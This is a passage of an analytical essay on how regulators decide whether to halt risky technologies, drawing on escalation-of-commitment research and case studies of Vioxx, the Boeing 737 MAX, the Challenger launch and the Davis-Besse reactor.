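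The agency's procedures once made refusing a drug even easier. Crout told the Senate that in the 1960s an approval needed the commissioner's signature, while a medical officer or division director could sign a refusal. By 1974 both decisions went to the same director. Grabowski wanted the agency to go further and, as Britain did, share decisions with outside experts whose careers did not depend on it. Sharing decisions would reduce the blame any one official could expect for approving a bad drug, but would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

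The FDA's treatment of "off-label" prescribing can be partly compared with its caution over new drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without asking the agency. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study of 160 drugs in 2001 that found little or no scientific support for 73% of such uses, and say that the FDA mostly ignores the practice. The reason is partly legal, since the agency regulates drugs and not doctors. But patients also get the drug by default in these cases, and officials who demand years of trials before approving a drug's first use have tolerated other uses with almost no evidence.

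## Reversing one's own approval, with Vioxx and the Boeing 737 MAX

Approving a drug changes the default, so that it stays on sale unless somebody withdraws it. Omission bias should therefore favour leaving it on sale. The officials who approved it may also be reluctant to withdraw it because doing so would suggest that they made a mistake. Persisting with a failing course because one chose it oneself is called escalation of commitment.

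Omission bias should slow down anyone who has to order a halt, while escalation of commitment should mainly slow down the people who gave the approval.

### Staw's experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw (1976) introduced the idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a manager at a struggling company that was about to spend an extra $10 million on research in one of its two divisions. Half of them chose the division, and the rest read that somebody else had chosen it. They then learned what had happened over the next five years. Either the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. On average, the division that had received the first investment got these amounts:

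| | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student made the first choice | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Somebody else made it | $9.4 million | $8.3 million |

Students who had picked a failing division gave it over $3 million more than students who had inherited one.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's case materials but replaced research spending with advertising or product design. All 365 of their participants made the first choice themselves. In five of seven comparisons, people whose division had done badly reinvested slightly less than people whose division had done well, and in the other two the difference could easily have been chance. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, kept Staw's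 original story and also analysed 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it.

Białek and his co-authors left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing. That might matter for officials, who have to explain their approvals in writing. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the step and still found little escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw.

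*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined 35 years of research on escalation and found that people responsible for the first decision did tend to persist more. Publication bias may have exaggerated the effect, which is a real worry given the failed replications. Responsibility probably matters in some settings, but the evidence is too uneven to assume that an official who is slow to withdraw an approval is defending it.

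### When persisting is reasonable

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students could not work out which division would earn more, so neither choice was a mistake. Research can take years to pay off, and a manager who expected early losses would have no reason to change course when they arrived.

Clearer information seems to help people stop. In Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), participants put money into marketing a software product. They first received either clear or ambiguous feedback, and then only bad results. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. They may simply have needed longer to recognise a failure.

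People can also have an innocent reason for persisting with their own decisions. They usually choose an option because they think it is the best one, and they may stick with it for the same reason. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which this preference accounted for the whole effect of being responsible for the first choice. Participants who had not made that choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Similarly, a reviewer might keep a drug on the market because they sincerely believe it is good.

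Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is happening, but some signs help. Waiting is easier to defend if officials know what evidence would settle the question and when it will arrive, and if the product will do little harm in the meantime. Self-justification is more likely if officials object to a study because of its conclusion, or if colleagues who had no part in the approval read the same evidence differently.

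### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. The drug appeared to cause fewer stomach ulcers than ibuprofen. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, and they showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004). Kweder was deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx. But David Graham, a scientist in the agency's Office of Drug Safety, told the Senate that one trial before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Both statements could be true, because a large relative increase in one trial may come from very few heart attacks and disappear when researchers pool all the trials.

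A stronger warning came in November 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks were five times as common among those taking high-dose Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and a placebo would have left them in pain.

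In April 2002, about 17 months later, the FDA approved a new label that described the VIGOR results and advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham thought the agency should have banned that dose. He complained that the information was not in the label's "Warnings" section and that doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before. But the FDA had to negotiate the label with Merck, because Congress did not give it the power to order safety changes to labels until 2007.

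Graham had meanwhile begun a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. The study covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, a rival drug, Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7 times at the high dose and 1.5 times at the low dose.

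Graham prepared to present the results at a conference in August 2004, concluding that nobody should use the high dose of Vioxx. He said managers threatened to stop him from presenting unless he changed that conclusion. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that the conclusions should change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning. Kweder told the Senate that reviewers had raised scientific questions about the study and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. The reviewers had also pointed out that the label already recommended taking the high dose for no more than five days.

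Graham said that on 22 September a manager in his office called the study "a scientific rumor". Five days later Merck contacted the FDA about a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo in people at risk of colon polyps. The trial's safety board had stopped it because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes from the eighteenth month onwards. PBS reported that the risk had doubled. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September.

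Graham's study attributed nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths to Vioxx. He preferred a higher range of 88,000 to 139,000 American cases, calculated by applying the risks in Merck's two trials to everyone who had taken the drug. If 30% to 40% of these cases were fatal, as he thought probable, Vioxx killed between about 26,000 and 56,000 Americans. The top of the range is doubtful because one of the trials, VIGOR, compared Vioxx with naproxen. If naproxen protects the heart to some extent, the calculation wrongly attributes to Vioxx some heart attacks that naproxen would have prevented. Even 28,000 cases would make this a very serious miss.

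### Why the FDA left Vioxx on the market

Kweder defended the FDA by saying it had been waiting for the right evidence. In studies of medical records, it is hard to separate a drug's effects from those of smoking, diabetes or aspirin, and the studies of Vioxx had conflicting results. Trials against a placebo could settle the matter, and several were under way. The FDA had required Merck to submit all the heart data from them. Kweder even credited the withdrawal to the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The early placebo results had also been reassuring, with a trial in Alzheimer's patients showing no added risk after 14 months.

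This is a good reason for having been unsure whether Vioxx was dangerous, but a weaker one for leaving the high dose on sale in the meantime. Millions of people were taking Vioxx, and most could have switched to another painkiller, so a false alarm would have done them little harm. The main exceptions were patients with a high risk of stomach bleeding. The reasoning behind the halting threshold implies that officials should have been willing to restrict the high dose well before they were sure.

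Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and in his experience it regarded the drug "as its own child". His own office could only try to persuade it. The email about his conference presentation supports him, because in it the agency's existing position is a reason to change a study's conclusion. So does the FDA's announcement in mid-August that it had approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. This approval resembles the second investment in Staw's experiment, although the reviewers may have judged the benefits to those children separately.

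Other evidence fits escalation less well. Managers in the Office of Drug Safety had not approved Vioxx, yet they sided with the people who had. Graham thought they wanted to please the more powerful office, which is a different motive from defending one's own decision. He also testified that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs over his career and that only two were still on sale, so approvals could be reversed. Reversals could be slow, though. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 but the American one only in March 2000. Graham was not a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior disputed his claims about the dangers of some other drugs.

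The burden of proof may explain officials' reluctance to reverse an approval as much as pride does. Graham said that the FDA treated an approved drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. The comparison is inexact, because passing a statistical test at the 95% level does not mean that a drug has a 95% chance of being dangerous. But he was right that approval reverses the burden of proof, and a reviewer who had no part in approving Vioxx would have had to apply the same rule.

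The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, examined the system at the FDA's request. Its 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, found an imbalance of authority between the office that approved drugs and the office that monitored them. It recommended putting a safety specialist on each review team and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It did not recommend a separate agency. The finding supports Graham's description of who held power, but it does not establish why they used it as they did.

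Graham asked the senators to picture the victims as airline passengers. His estimate was equivalent to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. Because heart attacks are common, doctors had no way of knowing which ones Vioxx had caused. Investigators examine every airliner crash, so an aviation regulator should get a much clearer warning.

### The first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The model had been in service for 17 months. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and the aircraft's software, known as MCAS, had repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

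The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It told airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals on how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that was tilting the nose down. The aircraft could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

In early December, FAA staff estimated that leaving the software as it was could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, even if 99 out of 100 crews followed the directive successfully. The FAA still let the aircraft fly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, gives the main account of this.

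The estimate of fifteen crashes makes a weaker case for a halt than it first appears to, because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If each flies for 25 years, that is one crash per 8,000 aircraft-years. About 350 were in service that winter. If the new software was eight months away, they would fly roughly 230 aircraft-years before it arrived, with about a 3% chance of another crash. At 190 deaths a crash, that is five or six expected deaths. Grounding the fleet would have stranded many travellers and cost airlines a great deal, so an official could have believed that the directive was enough.

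Officials should have doubted the estimate, because the same arithmetic gave only about a 2% chance of a crash during the model's first 17 months, when fewer aircraft were flying, and one had happened. The simpler explanation was that the true risk was higher, although unlucky coincidences do occur and regulators look hardest at designs that have already crashed. The assumption about pilots was an obvious weak point in the estimate.

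### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but could not bring the nose up by hand at that speed.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, noting that both crashes involved nearly new planes shortly after take-off, and Indonesia followed within hours. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and then the European Union did the same. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other country had supplied data that would justify it. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March because of new satellite data on the flight's path. The FAA followed that afternoon, citing the refined satellite data and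 evidence found at the crash site, which linked the accident to the earlier one.

Elwell later told Congress that the United States and Canada had been the first countries to act on data. The order of events partly supports this. Canada had relied on the FAA's certification instead of doing its own, so it had less to defend, yet it waited for the same satellite data. If American officials were only protecting their approval, it is hard to explain why Canada took almost as long.

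By waiting for data, the FAA chose to put the burden of proof on the case for grounding. The other regulators had no better information and decided that two similar crashes in five months were enough. They also had less to lose, because none of them had led the certification, most had no large aircraft maker that depended on the 737, and each country's grounding made the next one easier. By 13 March the FAA would have had almost nobody to share the blame for a third crash, so blame avoidance could explain the grounding as well as the delay.

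FAA staff disagreed about whether to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that engineers in the FAA's Seattle certification office had recommended grounding it. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another accident was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allowed. Senior officials preferred to wait for more detailed data. Escalation of commitment alone does not easily explain this disagreement, because the engineers who recommended grounding worked in the office closest to the original approval.

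The House report blames Boeing's mistakes and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to the report, the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and its managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Boeing had not told key FAA staff how powerful MCAS had become during development, so officials could have reversed the approval and truthfully said that the company had withheld information from them. Deference to Boeing therefore explains the decision to let the plane keep flying at least as well as reluctance to admit a mistake does.

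In both cases, the agency responded to the first serious warning with a measure short of a halt, a new label for Vioxx and new pilot instructions for the 737 MAX. Such measures can be sensible, but they also let officials respond without withdrawing their approval. In four experiments, Feldman and Wong found that bad results make people want to act, and that people persisted more (by 0.37 of a standard deviation) when the instructions described persisting as action and stopping as inaction. A label change or a pilot directive may also satisfy the urge to act. If so, officials should decide in advance how they will tell whether the lesser measure is working. Graham's evidence that high-dose Vioxx prescriptions had not fallen should have led officials to reconsider a halt.

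### Separating approval from withdrawal

If the people who approve a product are reluctant to withdraw it, an obvious remedy is to have someone else decide whether to withdraw it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this with 123 employees of an engineering firm who had managerial experience. The participants read that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a sale it would probably lose. They could stop, or risk the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Unlike Staw's experiment, this one had a right answer, which was to stop, because a 20% chance of $100,000 is worth only $20,000. Half were told to imagine that they had authorised the spending, and half that a predecessor had. The study reports "conditional support" for having different people make the two decisions.

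Later evidence is no firmer. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study of whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results suggest one reason, which is that a newcomer who shares the approver's opinion of the product will probably keep it going too. Moving the decision to a new office will therefore do little if the same kind of people work there and read the same reports.

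*Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. This is what we would expect if the remedy works. But new managers also benefit from declaring losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors. They may have raised false alarms by writing off some loans that would have recovered.

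Separation can also make the first decision worse. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which subordinates asked one superior for initial funding and another for continued funding. They understated costs more at the start because they had less to gain from a reputation for accurate forecasts, and this could cancel out the benefit of better decisions later. A drug company might also play down a risk to reviewers it will never face again. The reviewers might be less careful too if they expect another office to catch their mistakes.

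Another proposal keeps the same decision-maker but judges them on how they reached the decision instead of how it turned out. This has also fared badly. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a 2021 replication in which researchers copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not reproduce the effect.

None of these studies tested regulators, whose incentives may also distort their decisions. People will blame an office that can only withdraw products for every harmful one it misses, but give it no credit for the good ones it leaves alone. It may therefore halt products too readily, just as drug reviewers may refuse them too readily. The Institute of Medicine's proposal for joint authority avoids this by giving both offices a say, but the outcome then depends on the rule for settling disagreements. If both offices must agree to a halt, the product stays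 on the market whenever they are divided, as Vioxx did. If either can order a halt, one overly cautious office can take a useful drug away from everyone who depends on it.

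## The Challenger launch and who had to prove what

A rocket launch has the opposite default to a drug already on sale, because the rocket stays on the pad unless people approve the flight. At NASA, the US space agency, several layers of contractors and managers had to approve each space shuttle flight. The shuttle Challenger was launched on 28 January 1986 despite this rule, which ought to prevent misses. It broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch.

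### The evening of 27 January

The fullest record of that evening comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. NASA had called off the 27 January launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected an overnight low of 22°F (−6°C) and a temperature of 26°F at launch time.

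Thiokol's engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. Each joint had a primary ring, which gas pressure pushed into place in a fraction of a second at ignition, and a secondary ring as a backup. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the rings might seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

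Their main evidence was a flight in January 1985. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation*, the air was 66°F at launch, but after days of record cold the rings had warmed only to a calculated 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary ring in two joints and left the grease behind the ring jet black. But gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly said the leak on the colder flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get better data since October.

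The main teleconference began at 8:45 pm and linked 34 people in three places, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

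George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data did not change the accepted reasons for flying. He also objected to creating a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy later said that the remark was quoted out of context and that he believed only the people in the room with him had heard it.

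Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, but each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers.

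Accounts of the mood differ. Lund and Mason recalled a calm discussion of the facts, and Mason mentioned tests in which a ring with a large piece cut out had still sealed. The Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* includes a first-person account, evidently Boisjoly's, of the managers staring coldly at the engineers and Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

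At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. He said the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and the secondary ring would seal if the primary one didn't. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

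Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers there. He said that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the temperatures for which the motor was qualified. His fear of being blamed for allowing a disastrous launch made him want to halt it.

### How the burden of proof moved

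Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, when contractors normally had to show that it was safe. Lund gave the same account, although he had changed sides that evening. He was used to Marshall challenging him to show that the boosters were ready. This time he looked for a way to prove that they would not work, and could not find one. He said it took him several days to notice that the roles had switched.

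Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that cold would make the seals fail. Challenger's boosters had six of these joints, and five held even on the flight that killed the crew, so such a proof would have been wrong about five of the six. The engineers could have shown at most that cold made a failure more likely.

The 24 earlier successful flights did not prove much about safety either. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on every launch would complete 24 in a row 29% of the time. And none of those launches had O-rings as cold as Challenger's would be.

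NASA's formal rule still required proof of safety. About two weeks before a flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and successive levels of managers reviewed the certificates. Kilminster signed Thiokol's on 9 January, and NASA held its top-level review on 15 January. Nobody mentioned the O-rings in the certificate or at the review. After that, managers asked only whether anyone knew of a reason to stop. On the afternoon of 27 January they told staff to review the effects of the cold and call if they found a problem, so silence counted as approval.

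Certification probably did more than any argument on the telephone to change the default. It had made launching the normal course, and an objection looked like an attempt to interrupt it. Thiokol would also have had to contradict a certificate it had signed 18 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds that nobody had ever reopened a certified risk assessment on the eve of a launch, so the participants had no procedure for doing it.

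The written launch rules also did not cover the temperature of the joints. At about 11:30 pm Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to say that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, a problem the rules required them to discuss. He did not mention the argument over the O-rings, which concerned the crew's safety, because no rule had been broken and he considered the matter settled at his level. The next morning an inspection team measured a temperature of about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster and did not report it, because no launch rule set a limit for surface temperatures.

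A dispute about ice that morning shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, feared that ice on the launch tower might damage the heat-resistant tiles, although the ice did not end up causing the accident. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". If NASA had required proof of safety, this would have counted as a refusal to approve the launch. NASA's managers treated it as a reservation and went ahead, partly because their own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the shuttle. The Commission thought Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger.

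The two sides may also have had different halts in mind. Early that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. A delay of a few hours does so little harm compared with the loss of seven lives that even a small chance of failure would justify it. Mulloy was thinking about a permanent limit of 53°F, which could have grounded shuttles for much of the winter. He had some reason to call that figure arbitrary, since it was only the lowest temperature anyone had tried. But NASA could have postponed one launch and argued about the permanent limit afterwards. NASA may have been impatient because it had already delayed the flight five times, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

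### How many people have to agree

NASA's many approvals were supposed to make a miss unlikely. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, by the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993), develops a theory of how an agency's structure affects both false alarms and misses. It builds on Martin Landau's work on redundancy, which means having spare parts or people in case one fails. An extra reviewer can reduce either error, depending on whether that reviewer has the power to stop a launch or to approve one.

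Suppose three reviewers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, whether the launch is safe or unsafe. If all three must approve, an unsafe launch goes ahead only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A safe launch goes ahead only when all three are right, so they hold it 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. If any one of them can approve a launch, an unsafe launch goes ahead 27.1% of the time and a safe launch is held 0.1% of the time.

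| Who must approve the launch | Unsafe launch goes ahead (miss) | Safe launch is held (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| All three reviewers | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

On paper, NASA was in the second row, with the low rate of misses. But the arithmetic assumes that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely, and Challenger's reviewers relied on each other. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Hardy would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and accepted that approval once he had it. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard about the dispute at 5 am and was reassured by the signed fax. He said after the accident that he would have objected had he known that nearly all Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, though that was easier to say in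 hindsight. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the official above him, did not hear about the dispute before the launch.

Even partial dependence between reviewers makes them much more likely to all approve an unsafe launch. Suppose each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared analysis that misleads all three at once. All three will then approve an unsafe launch about 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if their errors were independent, and only half as often as a single reviewer would.

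Shared responsibility can also make reviewers less careful. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that NASA's reviews, which ended with signatures from all the responsible parties, in effect made nobody accountable. This is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that none can fairly be held responsible for it. But carelessness is a less serious problem than reviewers relying on the same bad information, because carelessness alone would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. If their errors were independent, three reviewers would each have to miss about 46% of unsafe launches to let through as many as one reviewer who missed 10%.

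Extra signatures have the opposite effect when a technology is already running and officials need approval to stop it. If three officials must all consent to a halt, and each is wrong 10% of the time, a dangerous technology keeps running 27.1% of the time. With five officials, the figure is 41%. A legislature that requires another signature to make a decision more careful will therefore prevent some misses if the signature is needed to launch, but cause more if it is needed to halt.

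A demand for proof of danger makes this worse. Suppose it leads each of the three officials, deciding independently, to refuse 30% of needed halts. The chance that at least one refuses a needed halt is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even though each official alone would usually approve it.

An agency that mainly wants to avoid misses should therefore require many consents to start something and few to stop it. This causes more false alarms. If any one of three officials could order a halt, they would stop a safe technology 27.1% of the time. That might be acceptable for a launch that can go ahead the next day, but not for a medicine that patients need every morning. Political pressure matters as well as structure. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration because politicians expect such agencies both to avoid delaying new technology and to prevent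 every serious accident.

### Pressure or habit

The Commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The Online Ethics Center's commentary adds that Thiokol's managers feared losing their position as sole supplier of the boosters.

If this is right, the prospect of blame gave Thiokol's managers a strong reason to approve the launch. A refusal would certainly anger NASA that night, while approval would bring blame only if the seals failed. If the chance of failure was 1%, a manager who cared only about avoiding blame would refuse only if a disaster would bring more than 100 times as much blame as a delay. The evidence about the managers' motives is indirect, however. Boisjoly felt that management was under great pressure, but Mason testified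 that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, which he would probably have said whether or not it was true.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the Commission focused too much on individuals' failings. She had expected to agree with the Commission. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she chose Challenger as a likely case of misconduct, then read the original documents and found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. She told Astronomy that the managers thought the launch was safe when they argued for it.

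Vaughan's explanation is the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept results that their own standards should have ruled out. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it first did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and let the next shuttle fly. Later damage seemed normal if it resembled what they had seen before, and when worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Flights with little or no damage in between suggested that their repairs had worked. They discounted the leak of January 1985 because such cold weather seemed unlikely to return.

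NASA's handling of its own warnings fits this pattern. After a secondary ring was damaged in 1985, NASA placed a formal "launch constraint" on later flights, which should have stopped them until somebody dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Each waiver was permitted, but together they reduced the constraint to a formality. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Vaughan attributes such ignorance to "structural secrecy", meaning that senior people depended on summaries from below and could miss a danger even when nobody was hiding it.

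The two accounts overlap more than Vaughan's criticism might suggest. The Commission also accepted that the managers closest to the boosters believed they had an ample safety margin, and it devoted a chapter to schedule pressure. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA's managers doubted the engineers, and Mulloy's telephone call about the parachutes supports it. It explains the half-hour in Utah less well, because Thiokol's engineers did not regard the cold as normal and their managers overruled them without new test results.

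The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 strengthens Vaughan's case. Foam had broken off and hit the wing during launch, as it had hit shuttles many times before. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how. The engineers could not prove there was damage without the photographs. By then, Vaughan notes, the managers NASA held responsible for Challenger had been transferred or had retired early, so the problem was not confined to a few people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew the same comparison in a chapter of its report, but Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it is not independent support.

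The disagreement matters because fear of blame changes how likely a disaster must seem before officials halt, while normalization makes a disaster seem less likely. If Thiokol's managers knew the risk was serious and gave in to a customer, harsher penalties for failing to stop a dangerous launch, or protection from the customer, might have changed their decision. If they sincerely thought the launch was safe, harsher penalties would have done little, because they did not expect a disaster to be punished for.

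Following procedure is one of the easiest ways to avoid blame, so Vaughan's evidence that people followed the rules does not rule out that they feared it. Hardy's request for a signed recommendation was routine, but it also left a record of who had advised the launch.

McDonald and Boisjoly had been right to object to the launch, but after they testified, Thiokol moved them into work with less direct contact with NASA. The company said it wanted to avoid friction, not to punish them. McDonald later led the redesign of the joint.

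After Columbia, the Board recommended an engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would decide what counted as an anomaly and whether to waive a technical requirement, and it would check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. This could help under either explanation, because its staff would not need to please the managers who wanted to fly and could estimate the danger themselves instead of relying on the estimate from the last flight.

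## Davis-Besse, the reactor that regulators let run on

Unlike a shuttle, which stays on the ground until enough people approve its launch, a licensed nuclear reactor keeps running until somebody stops it. In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, but decided not to issue it. The reactor ran until its owner stopped it the following February. Three weeks later, the owner found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid.

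### The order that nobody signed

Water circulates through the reactor under such high pressure that it stays liquid at about 600°F. The lid, a steel dome 6 inches thick, holds the pressure in. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid and guide the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode ordinary steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the lid.

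In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the reactor's lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. The NRC asked operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Operators had to shut down to inspect, and NRC staff chose the date mainly to give them time to arrange the shutdown.

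FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor for refuelling anyway. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles, and three had cracks of the more dangerous kind. FirstEnergy relied on its earlier inspections of the lid, but NRC staff found its photographs too poor to support an exception.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general, reconstructs what happened next. On 16 November the director of reactor regulation wrote that the agency could not assure public safety if the plant ran past December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection to the draft order. On 21 November it went to the five commissioners who head the NRC, with notice that staff intended to issue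 it after five working days.

Around 27 November, the director had a manager tell FirstEnergy's president about the order and ask what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list of measures that afternoon. The company would stop the reactor on 16 February, the earliest it could get new fuel. Until then, it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F and have an operator ready to respond to a leak.

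Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day to discuss the offer, and they voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people wanted the order. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would break off, or something equally serious would happen, before 16 February, and nobody did.

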